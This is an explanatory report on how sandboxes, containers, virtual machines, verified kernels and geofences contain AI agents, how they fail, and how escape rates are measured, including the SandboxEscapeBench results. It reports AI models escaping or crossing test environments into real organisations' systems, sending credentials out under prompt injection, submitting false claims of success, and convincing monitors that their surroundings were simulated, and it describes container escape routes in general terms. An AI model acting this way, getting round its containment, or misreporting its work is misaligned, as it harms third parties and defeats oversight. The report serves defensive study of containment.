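# Sandboxes, network limits, accounts and geofences as boundaries for autonomous AI agents

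## What a containment boundary is and how its dependability is measured

A containment boundary is a technical limit on where an AI agent or an autonomous machine can act, enforced from outside the agent. An agent here is an AI model that works on a task by taking actions through tools, such as running code or opening web pages. The limit may be a sandbox (an isolated computing environment where the agent's code runs), a restriction on the network connections the sandbox can open, or an account with limited permissions. For a drone, it is usually a geofence, a boundary drawn on a map and enforced by a machine that tracks its own position.

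Agents now work for hours without anyone approving each step, so much of their safety depends on the boundary around them. Boundaries do fail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's models got out of an isolated test environment in July 2026 and broke into another company's systems. How much trust a boundary deserves depends on how it works, how it can fail, and what a record of successes or failures can prove.

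### Boundaries and instructions

An instruction also limits an agent, but only if the agent obeys it. Anthropic's engineering post *How we contain Claude across products* distinguishes prompts and training, which shape what an agent tends to do, from sandboxes and network controls, which determine what it can do.

The same post includes evidence of how far tendencies can be trusted. One standard test is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read. Single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time, while attackers who could make 100 attempts and adapt succeeded 5 to 6 percent of the time. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a harmful prompt disguised as routine work. Claude sent confidential credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 tries. Nothing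 about the request looked out of place because it came from the user, and Anthropic concluded that only limits in the environment would have stopped the attack.

In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey of 39 papers, Rashidi (2026) argues that a well-behaved model can still do damage if nothing around it constrains its actions. Likewise, an attacker who has taken over a model gains nothing from an action that the surrounding system blocks.

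Instructions are still worth giving. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and placed something useful outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Simple measures, including describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, cut this rate by up to 96 percent. Even a 96 percent cut to a rate of one in three would leave about one case in 75.

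Telling an agent that a boundary exists does not create one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but the machines were online. Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations.

### The parts of a boundary

A boundary has four parts. The examples for all four are Claude Cowork, an Anthropic assistant that runs on an office worker's computer, and an imaginary drone that surveys a quarry.

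The permitted area is the space in which the agent may act. For Cowork, it is mainly a folder that the user selects, and code running in the sandbox cannot access the user's other files. For the drone, it is defined by the quarry's outline on a map and a maximum height.

The point of enforcement is the component that stops the agent at the boundary. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel (the core of an operating system), and a program called a hypervisor keeps it separate from the real computer. On the drone, the flight controller compares the position from the satellite receiver with the stored outline and halts the aircraft at the edge. A boundary is much less dependable if the agent can tamper with this component. Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms around Cowork's virtual machine, but only two sit outside the virtual machine's kernel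 and would keep working if the agent took full control inside. The drone has a similar weakness if its route-planning software can rewrite the flight controller's settings.

Boundaries also have deliberate openings, because an agent that can reach nothing is seldom useful. Cowork must contact Anthropic's servers to function, and the drone may need a corridor across a public road to reach its charging station.

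The last part is a way to detect a crossing. Cowork produces event logs that administrators can collect; the drone sounds an alarm on the pilot's controller and records its track. Strong enforcement can make detection harder. The virtual machine that contained Claude also kept out customers' security-monitoring software, and Anthropic concedes that logs collected afterwards are not as good as live monitoring. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind AI capabilities generally.

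A crossing is any action outside the intended area, including one through an opening that somebody left by mistake. An escape is a crossing in which the agent defeats the enforcement. Circumvention is when a human operator deliberately disables, overrides or avoids the boundary. Claude's break-ins from the misconfigured test machines were crossings but not escapes, because the route to the internet was already open.

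### The confinement problem and the 2017 guidelines

The question is much older than AI agents. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data and be sure that it would not pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson noted that the customer can tell a program works badly from its wrong answers, but generally sees no sign of a leak.

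Forbidding a program to call any other program is enough to confine it, but Lampson dismissed this rule as "quite impractical", because even ordinary requests to the operating system can carry information out. The alternative was to let the confined program call only programs that are themselves confined or that the customer trusts. The trusted part, the supervisor (roughly, the operating system), must then block every path by which information could leave.

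Lampson sorted those paths into three groups. Storage channels are places where the confined program can write and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels, such as the bill for the service, are meant to carry information but can carry more than they should. Covert channels, such as the program's effect on system load, were never meant for communication. For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed letting the customer determine what goes into them and making the supervisor enforce it. Where that is too burdensome, a customer who can tolerate some leakage can instead limit how much a covert channel carries. Lampson thought it possible to build a trustworthy supervisor but doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, a doubt that applies to every boundary with a deliberate opening.

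Lampson worried about information getting out. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) considered a harder case, in which the confined program is an intelligent system that might try to escape, tamper with its own tests or persuade its keepers to help it. They were writing about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a person at most mental tasks. They saw containment as a way for researchers to study such a system while working to make it safe in itself, not as a lasting answer to its dangers.

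They divided the work into seven problems:

- modelling the threat
- trading security against usability
- choosing concrete mechanisms
- managing sensitive information
- human factors
- tripwires, which shut the system down when they detect something abnormal
- graceful degradation, so that one broken component does not bring down the whole

For the last of these, they proposed layering dissimilar mechanisms so that an agent could attack an outer layer only after breaking the inner ones. The tripwires would ideally sit in the outer layers, where the agent would have the most trouble finding them.

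Babcock and colleagues also graded containment by how much it burdens its users. Heavy containment should withstand a superintelligent system, for instance by limiting its output to a few yes-or-no answers. Medium containment adds a modest burden that a responsible laboratory would accept. Light containment is simple and convenient, and includes virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes. Most of the boundaries around today's commercial agents are therefore light containment, which Babcock and colleagues thought unlikely to suffice for a superintelligence.

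They advised withholding from the system any information about its surroundings that might help it get out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later took similar precautions when it placed an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that the agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of its research.

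### Five kinds of failure

Misconfiguration is a setting that leaves a boundary weaker than its owner intended. The test machines with live internet access were misconfigured because Anthropic and the contractor that built the tests had misunderstood each other. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, says that the company had relied largely on the configuration of the environment and needed a process for verifying that a sandbox was sealed. A drone operator also misconfigures a boundary by entering a ceiling of 400, meaning feet, into software that expects metres.

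A boundary has a software defect when its settings are correct but the program enforcing them contains an error. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported flaws in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, including three that allowed code to run before the user had consented to anything. A flight controller might also miscalculate the edge of an oddly shaped geofence. Such defects are common. Babcock and colleagues found that a critical vulnerability had been discovered within the previous two years in every major sandboxing or virtualisation product they examined.

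An agent can misuse a permitted opening even when every part of the boundary works as designed. In one case that an outside party reported to Anthropic, a malicious file led Claude to upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service. The network filter allowed the traffic because the destination was on its approved list. This is a modern example of Lampson's legitimate channel. The quarry drone would do something similar if it used its corridor across the road to film the neighbours.

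An otherwise sound boundary fails when its information about position or state is wrong. If the drone's receiver places it 50 metres west of its true position, the geofence will keep it inside the wrong area. Similarly, a program may check that an action is allowed and then carry it out a moment later, when the facts have changed. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The categories overlap somewhat, since Rashidi interprets one of the Claude Code defects as a race condition of this type.

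Engineers can do least about an operator who removes the boundary. A pilot switches off the geofence to finish a job, or a programmer runs the agent outside its sandbox because a tool will not install. Babcock and colleagues expected the researchers reading their paper to break something critical to security if the container got in their way, and to ignore or disable tripwires that seemed to raise false alarms. Approval prompts lose their effect more gradually. Claude Code's users approved roughly 93 percent of the requests they saw, and paid less attention to each as the number grew.

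### Rates, denominators and delays

The simplest measure of a boundary is the number of crossings per run, where a run is one attempt by an agent at one task. This works well when runs are alike, but agents' runs vary widely in length. The runs in which Claude reached real systems took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, while other jobs take minutes. Crossings per hour of operation, or per flight hour for drones, are a fairer comparison. Even an hourly rate can mislead if one agent does far more work in an hour than another. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, found that success at escaping rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of text a model could process in an attempt.

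A failure rate also depends on its denominator, which can matter more than the count of failures. In July 2026 Anthropic reported unauthorised access in six of the 141,006 runs it had reviewed, or about 4 in 100,000. BTW Media, a small news outlet, objected to turning such figures into a failure rate, because the runs differed in model, configuration and date. The objection is sound, and Anthropic's later figures support it. By September, Anthropic had found a seventh run and had widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, many of them from work unrelated to hacking. That gives a rate of about 1.5 in 100 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than the first, even though no boundary had become stronger.

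Claude could have obtained internet access in all 141,006 runs, so the rate of six in 141,006 combines the chance that a boundary was open with the chance that an agent then went through it and did harm. The Siren tests supply the weakness and the temptation every time, so they measure only the agent's behaviour. This is one reason their rates, a fifth to a third, are so much higher. To predict crossings in ordinary use, an owner needs to know both how often a boundary is open and how often an agent goes through an open one.

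Detection delay is a separate measure, and it limits how far the others can be trusted. The earliest incident in the July report dated from April, and Anthropic identified it on 24 July. The seventh run took place in January but came to light only in August, because the first search missed it. By the time of the July report, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. When detection takes three to seven months, a clean record for the latest quarter is weak evidence that no incidents occurred.

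### The rule of three

If an agent completes 10,000 runs without escaping, its true escape rate may still be above zero. Surgeons face the same problem when they report a series of operations without complications. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) offers them a shortcut, taken from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. After n cases with no bad outcome, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is about 3/n.

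The derivation is short. If each run has a probability p of an escape, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent, so

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 10,000 clean runs, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were that high, all 10,000 runs would still be clean about one time in twenty. An operator who then does a million runs cannot rule out 300 escapes. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean runs. The rule also works for time, so 10,000 flight hours without a crossing give an upper bound of about 3 crossings per 10,000 hours.

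A short series of tests proves very little. Eypasch and colleagues restrict the approximation to more than 30 cases. With the exact formula, five attempts without a failure still leave an upper bound of 45 percent on the failure rate.

The calculation also assumes that monitoring would catch every escape. If it catches only half, the bound doubles, to 6 in 10,000 in the example. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed one of the three incidents in its July report, because the model had argued convincingly that its surroundings were simulated.

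*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, states that the rule requires independent trials, but agents' runs are often not independent. Four of the six runs in Anthropic's July report came from the same test and hit the same company. A misconfigured environment exposes every run inside it. If 10,000 runs share ten environments, the sample for judging whether environments are properly sealed is closer to ten than to 10,000, and ten clean results give an upper bound of about 26 percent on the share that are not.

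Finally, the bound holds only for agents and conditions like those tested. Marchand and colleagues gave each model five attempts at each of 18 escape tasks, graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty. At first, no model succeeded at levels 4 or 5. Within two months of publication, they had to revise the paper because a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, did so well that the benchmark could no longer measure its limits. The later models could also use up to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per attempt, compared with 2.5 million for the earlier ones. The earlier results of zero were accurate for the models and allowances tested, but more repetitions would not have shown what the next model could do.

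## How containers and virtual machines isolate a program, and their record of escapes

Most sandboxes around AI agents are containers or virtual machines, which are both much older than the agents. Cloud companies use them to run many customers' programs on one computer, the host, without letting one customer's program interfere with another's. A container, unlike a virtual machine, shares the host's kernel. This difference matters even for ordinary operations such as reading a file.

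### An ordinary program and a container

To read a file from disk, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel that names the file. The kernel finds the file, checks that the program's user may read it, and copies the contents into the program's memory. This protects other files as long as their permissions are set correctly and the kernel has no flaw that the program can trigger. In Linux and other mainstream systems, the whole kernel has full control of the hardware, so a flaw in an obscure device driver may be as useful to an attacker as one in the code that checks permissions.

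Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, according to *seL4* (Heiser, 2026), an article about a much smaller kernel. An old rule of thumb is that programmers leave one to three bugs in every thousand lines, so ten million lines would contain 10,000 to 30,000 bugs. Few of these would help an attacker, but Heiser also counts about ten critical Linux exploits a year in the vulnerability list of MITRE, an American non-profit organisation.

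In a container, the program makes the same system call to the same kernel as it would outside one, but the kernel handles it differently. Kernel features called namespaces give the program a private view of the computer. The kernel looks up any path the program requests within the container's own set of files, so the program has no path to the host's other files. Other features block system calls the program should not need and limit its memory and processor time.

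The weakness of this arrangement is that the program still makes system calls directly to the kernel that confines it. gVisor, an open-source project that makes a different kind of sandbox, describes such a program as "only one system call away from host compromise". Filters reduce the number of calls available, but an attacker can still use a flaw in any call that remains. Filters also have to fit the program. Some programs need calls too broad to filter safely, and a filter loose enough for every program exposes most of the kernel.

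A container's isolation also depends on its runtime, the software that sets up the namespaces and filters before the program starts. According to the threat model of containerd, a widely used runtime, anyone with access to containerd's control channel has the equivalent of full control of the host. The threat model also treats plugins as trusted code, and containerd enforces no boundary against them. The maintainers commit to stopping a container from gaining more privileges than its settings allow, but containerd isn't responsible for keeping two containers apart if their settings tell them to share a network.

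### A second kernel in between

gVisor puts another kernel between the program and the host. A component called the Sentry intercepts every system call and handles it with its own version of the Linux functions. If a program asks for its process number, for example, the Sentry looks it up in a table of its own, and the host kernel never sees the question.

Reading a file takes more steps, because the file may be on the host. The Sentry requests the file from the Gofer, a helper process that manages the container's files, and the Gofer returns an open connection to it. The Sentry then reads through that connection with its own system call and gives the contents to the program. gVisor's *Security Model* explains that the host kernel does some work for the program here, but the program cannot choose the details of the request that the kernel receives.

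To break out, a program needs a flaw in the Sentry and then another in the host kernel, reachable through the few system calls the Sentry may make. The two kernels share no code, so the same bug is unlikely to be in both. The developers also wrote the Sentry in Go, a language that prevents most of the memory errors behind traditional kernel exploits. The Gofer has somewhat wider rights than the Sentry, so flaws in its code matter too.

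The Sentry normally cannot open files or create network connections on the host, but optional settings can allow it to do either. Programs can use only the Linux features that gVisor's developers have rebuilt, which limits compatibility. gVisor also cannot protect against failures that occur before it starts. For instance, a flaw in containerd might cause it to launch a container without gVisor.

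### Virtual machines, large and small

Inside a virtual machine, the file request goes to the guest kernel, an ordinary kernel that belongs to the virtual machine. It checks the permissions and finds where the file is on its disk. The disk is simulated, and its contents are usually stored in one large file on the host. When the guest kernel tries to read from the disk, the processor pauses the virtual machine and hands control to the hypervisor. Software on the host then fetches the right part of the large file, and the virtual machine resumes. Often the guest kernel doesn't need to read the disk, because it has kept a copy of the data in memory from an earlier read.

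If the program finds a flaw in the guest kernel, it gains control of the virtual machine but is still inside it. To get out, it needs a flaw in the hypervisor, in the software that simulates the disk and other devices, or in the processor. MITRE's *MID 015*, guidance for designers of embedded devices, notes that kernels typically expose more to attack than hypervisors do. Containers are therefore "generally considered to be a weaker form of isolation", although designers can combine containers with virtual machines.

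gVisor's developers call virtual machines the gold standard of isolation, but they deny that virtualisation hardware makes a system safe by itself. Code that simulates a device can be more complicated than a simple system call. The supporting software on the host often runs outside any sandbox, so a flaw there, though rare, may give an attacker full access to the host. The developers have a rival design to promote, but they are right that a virtual machine's isolation depends on the security of the code that serves its devices.

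One response is to give the virtual machine fewer devices. Amazon first ran Lambda, its service for running customers' code on demand, on traditional virtual machines. Customers wanted it to scale faster and respond sooner, but the engineers could not achieve that with traditional virtual machines, according to Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020). They built Firecracker, which creates very small virtual machines (microVMs), and released it as open-source software in November 2018. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes the design. A file request in a microVM still passes through a guest kernel and a simulated disk, as it does in a large virtual machine, but there is less code along the way for an attacker to probe. The guest kernel remains separate from the host's, and the microVM starts about as quickly as a container.

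Marchand and colleagues report that the largest providers of AI services typically rely on these stronger designs, either gVisor or microVMs such as Firecracker. But much open-source agent software, and many tools on programmers' own computers, use standard Docker containers because they are fast and compatible with most programs. These containers share the host's kernel, which NVIDIA advises against. It recommends using virtualisation to give an agent's sandbox a separate kernel.

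All these designs leave some of Lampson's covert channels open. Programs that share a processor can sometimes infer each other's data from small timing differences, without making a suspicious system call. gVisor does not generally protect against this, and its *Security Model* describes a processor flaw that could let a program in one virtual machine attack another on the same core. Protection has to come from the host's kernel, the processor's maker, or an owner who runs each sensitive job on its own machine.

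### How people have broken out

Human attackers escaped sandboxes long before AI agents could try, and they gained much of their experience on web browsers. Any web page may contain a program written by a stranger, so modern browsers run pages in processes with very few rights. An attacker usually needs one flaw to take over such a process and another, in the kernel or a more trusted part of the browser, to escape it. Attackers have repeatedly found such pairs of flaws.

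Kernel flaws threaten containers most directly. gVisor's developers give the example of a flaw in Linux's memory management that let an ordinary program take control of memory belonging to the system. It was a race condition, an error that appears only when operations happen in an unexpected order. Another flaw was in the handling of an unusual processor event. A program could trigger it without any particular system call, so filtering calls would not have helped. It also affected the Xen hypervisor, which left virtual machines running on Xen exposed.

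Container runtimes have also had flaws that allowed escapes. Docker and many other container systems start their containers with a small runtime called runc. In the US government's vulnerability database, Rashidi confirmed a runc flaw from 2024 that let a specially prepared container reach the host's files. The flaw was older than most agent tools, but any agent sandbox built on runc had it until the owner installed the fix. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities a technical overview* (2025), from the foundation that looks after many container projects, describes several more flaws from 2025 in how runc handled special files while preparing a container, some of them race conditions. Two of these scored 7.3 on the usual ten-point severity scale.

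NanoVMs' *last year in container security* counts sixteen container escapes between the start of 2025 and early February 2026. Eight were in runtimes, and the others were in surrounding software, such as the orchestrators that manage large numbers of containers. NanoVMs sells an alternative to containers, so it has a reason to count generously, but even half that number would mean a new escape every couple of months.

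The broadest catalogue comes from Jarkas, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *A Container Security Survey*, who brought together more than 200 documented weaknesses. They sorted them into five layers:

- orchestration, the software that starts and manages containers across many machines
- the application inside the container
- the engine and runtime that create the container
- the host and its kernel
- the hardware

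*A Systematic Mapping Study on Risks and Vulnerabilities in Software Containers* (2025) reports that the survey also makes a finer division, into 47 categories and 11 routes of attack. The catalogue shows that strengthening the kernel alone would leave many weaknesses in place, because a container can also fail through the software above the kernel or the hardware below it.

The figure of 200 is not a count of ways to escape, however, because a weakness in an application may give an attacker control of that application and nothing else. When Marchand and colleagues used the survey to design their escape tests for AI models, they left out the application layer because its flaws depend on what software the owner runs. They also left out hardware because including it would have required special equipment and precise timing.

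Prize contests provide another kind of evidence, because entrants must demonstrate their attacks in front of judges. Pwn2Own, the best known, pays for flaws that the product's maker does not yet know about. Rashidi reports that its 2026 Berlin event paid $1,298,250 for 47 such flaws, or about $27,600 each. That total covers every kind of product in the contest, most of which were not sandboxes.

The same event had a new category for AI coding agents, in which people attacked the agents' software. Entrants had to break a security boundary during normal use. Talking a model into saying something forbidden did not count, and neither did attacks that required the user to have turned the safeguards off. Entrants still demonstrated flaws in all three products, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the programming tool Cursor. In several attempts on Claude Code and Codex, the company already knew about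 the flaw but had not fixed it.

### What these records can show

These databases, surveys and contests show that people keep finding defects in containers, in kernels and, less often, in hypervisors, so a current sandbox probably has some too. But an owner cannot use these records to predict how often a particular sandbox will fail in use.

A vulnerability database lists known flaws, but not how many sandboxes are in use or how often someone tries to break out of them. A hundred flaws in software that runs billions of containers may lead to few escapes per container, while a single flaw in a rarely used product may expose everyone who has it. The number of known flaws also depends on how hard people look for them. If a company doubles its security team or offers a large prize for finding flaws, that number will probably rise while the product gets safer, because the company fixes what people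 find.

It is hard to tell from reported escapes exactly how much better virtual machines are than containers at isolating a program. Fewer reports of hypervisor escapes could mean that hypervisors have fewer flaws, which is likely because they have less code to attack. It could also mean that fewer people have the skill or motive to look for those flaws. A comparison would need the same attackers to spend the same effort on each design. Rashidi found that researchers test isolation designs against attackers but almost never compare the designs on a shared benchmark.

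One study scanned 2,500 ready-made container images for known vulnerabilities. *Threat Modeling and Security Analysis of Containers* (2021) criticises it for examining each image alone and with default settings, which is not how owners use containers. The same survey describes an earlier collection of 223 exploits relevant to containers, which its compilers used mainly to study how a program gains extra privileges and how to configure the kernel's defences. The collection is a good guide to which settings matter, but it can't show how often containers fail, because nobody recorded the unsuccessful attacks.

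The records are more useful for estimating exposure. Suppose an owner used every product on NanoVMs' list and installed each fix a week after the flaw became public. With sixteen flaws over about 57 weeks, the owner would be open to a publicly known escape for up to 16 weeks, or 28 percent of the time. A real owner uses only a few of these products, so the figure should be much lower, and installing fixes within a day would cut it by another factor of seven. Faster fixes would not protect the owner before a flaw becomes public, when an attacker may already have found it.

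### The NCSC's advice for agents

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents in August 2026, in response to several recent incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had approved or intended. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the advice as a call for sandboxing, human oversight and tight access control. The NCSC plans to replace the advice with formal guidance.

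*NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the NCSC wants organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs before they choose technical controls. An agent that only makes suggestions can do less damage than one that acts alone, so its boundaries can be weaker. The NCSC also tells organisations not to rely on the model's built-in safety features.

The lowest level on the NCSC's scale of isolation is an agent that runs alongside other work with no isolation, and the highest is an agent on dedicated hardware, according to the technology news site DIGIT. The NCSC warns that agents might find and exploit weak settings or flaws in the controls around them, and so escape from a sandbox.

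Dedicated hardware limits what an agent can reach if it escapes, though it does not make an escape less likely. An agent that breaks out of a virtual machine on a shared server may reach other customers' data. On a dedicated machine, it reaches an almost empty computer, with no other customers' programs whose secrets it could infer through the processor. It may still have a network connection, which needs its own boundary.

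### What the proof of seL4 guarantees

Engineers can try to prove that a kernel has no flaws, rather than keep finding and fixing them. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, meaning a kernel that leaves out everything that can run as an ordinary program. Heiser, who is closely involved in the project, says it has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, about a thousandth as many as a conventional kernel.

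The seL4 kernel does not implement files, so a separate program, the file server, manages them. To send it a request, the agent's program must hold a capability, a token that grants the right to use one particular object, such as a channel to the server. The kernel checks the token before delivering the request, so a program without the right token cannot contact the file server.

On 29 July 2009, the seL4 team completed a proof that the kernel's C code does exactly what its specification describes. A computer checked every step. Code can match a flawed specification, so the team also proved that the specification enforces security. According to the team, a program cannot change data without authorisation, interfere with another program's access to resources, or learn another program's information without permission. On some processors, a further proof covers the compiled machine code, so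 owners do not have to trust the compiler. Together, these proofs rule out whole classes of ordinary kernel flaws, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory allocated to it.

The first proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C. Heiser adds that the effort grows with the square of the specification's length. If that held at larger scales, a kernel with a specification 100 times as long would need 10,000 times the work, or 110,000 person-years. People did the first proof largely by hand, but AI models began to write security proofs for ordinary software in 2026, so future proofs may take less work.

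The seL4 proofs hold only if their assumptions do. Klein (2009) assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were correct. Proofs about the machine code have since removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions, which include the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors and 1,200 lines that start the system. The hardware must also work as its makers describe, and devices that can write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing, so some covert channels remain even in a verified kernel.

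Most of these assumptions have caused trouble in practice. Since 2009, the project's developers have found small defects in every kind of code that the proofs leave out. They say they have found no functional error in the verified code over the same period. That result is remarkable, even though the project reported it itself, because 10,000 lines of normal code would contain 10 to 30 bugs by Heiser's rule of thumb.

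Some recent defects were serious. The notes for version 16.0.0, which seL4 (2026) released on 22 July, list three security fixes. One removed a flaw that let a program with enough privileges crash the whole system, and which affected some verified versions because the proof assumed that the code managing the caches was correct. Another fixed a small leak between programs on Arm processors, also through code that the proof assumed was correct. The third closed an escape from a virtual machine that could have given an attacker full control of the kernel. The escape required help from both the program inside the virtual machine and the software managing it. The flaw had been present for three major releases in an unverified version for Intel-type processors.

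A later release, 17.0.0, followed an audit of the code outside the proofs, and the seL4 project thanked Anthropic for reporting several of the issues. The proofs had made this audit much easier because they leave only a short list of places where a verified version of seL4 could have a flaw, whereas anyone looking for a flaw in Linux has millions of lines to search. The list is public, so attackers can use it too.

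The full guarantee is available only on some machines. The security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors are now complete. For 64-bit Intel-type processors, which most servers use, seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists only the proof that the code matches its specification, and that proof requires virtual machine support to be switched off. Heiser notes that verification still covers only single-core systems, while nearly every modern server has many cores. The typical machine that hosts AI agents could therefore run seL4, but without most of the proofs.

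At a hacking conference in 2021, DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited people to take over a drone protected by seL4, and nobody succeeded. This is weak evidence because it was one event and the number of attempts is unknown, but the seL4 kernel has also protected autonomous aircraft for years and has been in mass-produced electric cars since 2024.

Even a perfect kernel leaves two gaps in an agent's containment. First, the file server and other services are ordinary programs, and a bug in one could give the agent the wrong file through a channel that the kernel rightly allows. Second, the owner has to specify correctly who may access what. A verified tool can configure some systems to match that specification, but it cannot check whether the specification is what the owner meant. A kernel proven correct would not have kept Claude inside Anthropic's misconfigured test machines,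 because their settings allowed the traffic.

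## Tests of whether AI agents can leave a sandbox

One of the earliest published cases of a model getting out of its test environment also involved a misconfigured machine. OpenAI reported it in 2024 in the system card for its o1 model, a document about the model's abilities and risks. The model was taking a capture-the-flag test, which requires breaking into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. According to Marchand and colleagues, the host had an exposed control interface for its containers, and o1 found it and used it to read protected files.

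The opening was accidental, so the case shows only that a model could exploit one particular mistake. To learn which weaknesses models can exploit, and how reliably, researchers need sandboxes with known faults and many attempts at each. Rashidi counts six papers that test agents against their boundaries in some way, but they measure different things. RedCode tests whether an agent will run or write risky code, using more than 4,000 cases and 19 models. SandboxEval tests the sandbox itself by running untrusted code in a framework for AI safety tests and checking for leaked data, altered files and unwanted network connections.

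One of the six is SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 escape tasks that Marchand and colleagues at the University of Oxford and AISI built in 2026. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* introduces it as the first systematic test of whether agents can break out.

### A sandbox inside a sandbox

An agent that passes an escape test on an ordinary computer gains access to that computer. Marchand and colleagues avoided this by putting each container inside a virtual machine. The flag is in a file on the virtual machine's disk, and the container should prevent the agent from reading it. An agent that leaves the container can read the file but is still inside the virtual machine.

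Each task has a different planted weakness, and someone had already published a working attack for each one. Four weaknesses are in orchestration software, eight in the engine or runtime, and six in the kernel. Some are careless settings, such as a container with far more privileges than it needs. Others are old software bugs that an update would have fixed.

A security expert set the difficulty levels, mainly by how long a professional with experience of container escapes would need. Level 1 tasks would take less than ten minutes and level 5 tasks one to two hours. Two other experts rated the difficulty independently, and the three ratings for each task were always within two levels of each other.

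The agent has a command line inside the container, usually with full administrator rights there. It has a network connection but no search tool. The prompt states that the agent is helping an ethical security company, is in a container and has to escape, but doesn't identify the weakness. Each model had five attempts per task, or 90 in total.

Marchand and colleagues count any route to the flag as an escape, including one through a misconfigured setting, but the agent must submit the flag's exact text. This requirement was necessary because some models falsely claimed success. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 87 percent of the failed attempts that the researchers checked for false claims, and it submitted an average of 21 wrong flags per attempt.

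### The first results

The table shows the percentage of successful attempts for most of the models in Marchand and colleagues' full results. The last four models came later and had a larger token budget.

| Model | Token limit | Level 1 (3 tasks) | Level 2 (3 tasks) | Level 3 (7 tasks) | Level 4 (2 tasks) | Level 5 (3 tasks) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100 | 100 | 41 | 0 | 14 | 52 |
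| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 100 | 100 | 41 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100 | 100 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 87 | 73 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 67 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5 million | 80 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 47 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 100 | 100 | 69 | 0 | 33 | 66 |
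| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 100 | 87 | 66 | 0 | 47 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 100 | 100 | 71 | 0 | 47 | 68 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 100 | 100 | 86 | 30 | 87 | 84 |

GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the best of the first models, never failed at levels 1 and 2. They succeeded about 40 percent of the time at level 3, though with only about 35 attempts each, the true rate could be anywhere from 26 to 56 percent. Marchand and colleagues report no success at levels 4 and 5 in their text, but their full table lists two successes by Opus 4.5 on one level 5 task. The model had found an unintended route on that task during development, which may be why they left these successes out of the text.

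The easy tasks probably matter most to owners. Most of the weaknesses in these tasks are the kind of bad settings found in programmers' own tools and in hastily built test systems. A container with one of these mistakes gave no protection against the better models of late 2025.

A low score may reflect reluctance as well as weak skills. GPT-5.2 did much worse than the older GPT-5, and Marchand and colleagues suggest that later training may have weakened its skills as an agent. In their transcripts, GPT-5.2 also used refusal language in about 46 percent of its attempts, often with a request for proof of authorisation, and in 92 percent of the failures it stopped before its tokens ran out. A different prompt might overcome this reluctance, so a low score does not show that such a model is unable to escape.

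In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 which weakness to look for. This hint helped both models a lot when they had fewer than 100,000 tokens, so finding the weakness was a large part of the early work. With more tokens, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5.

Each doubling of the token budget raised the average success rate by about the same number of percentage points. This pattern holds across many tasks, but a single task may go from no successes to many at some threshold. A model that fails at 100,000 tokens may therefore succeed at a million. Many attempts cost only about a dollar each, so an attacker, or an agent that nobody controls, could afford a lot of them.

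### The update of 2026

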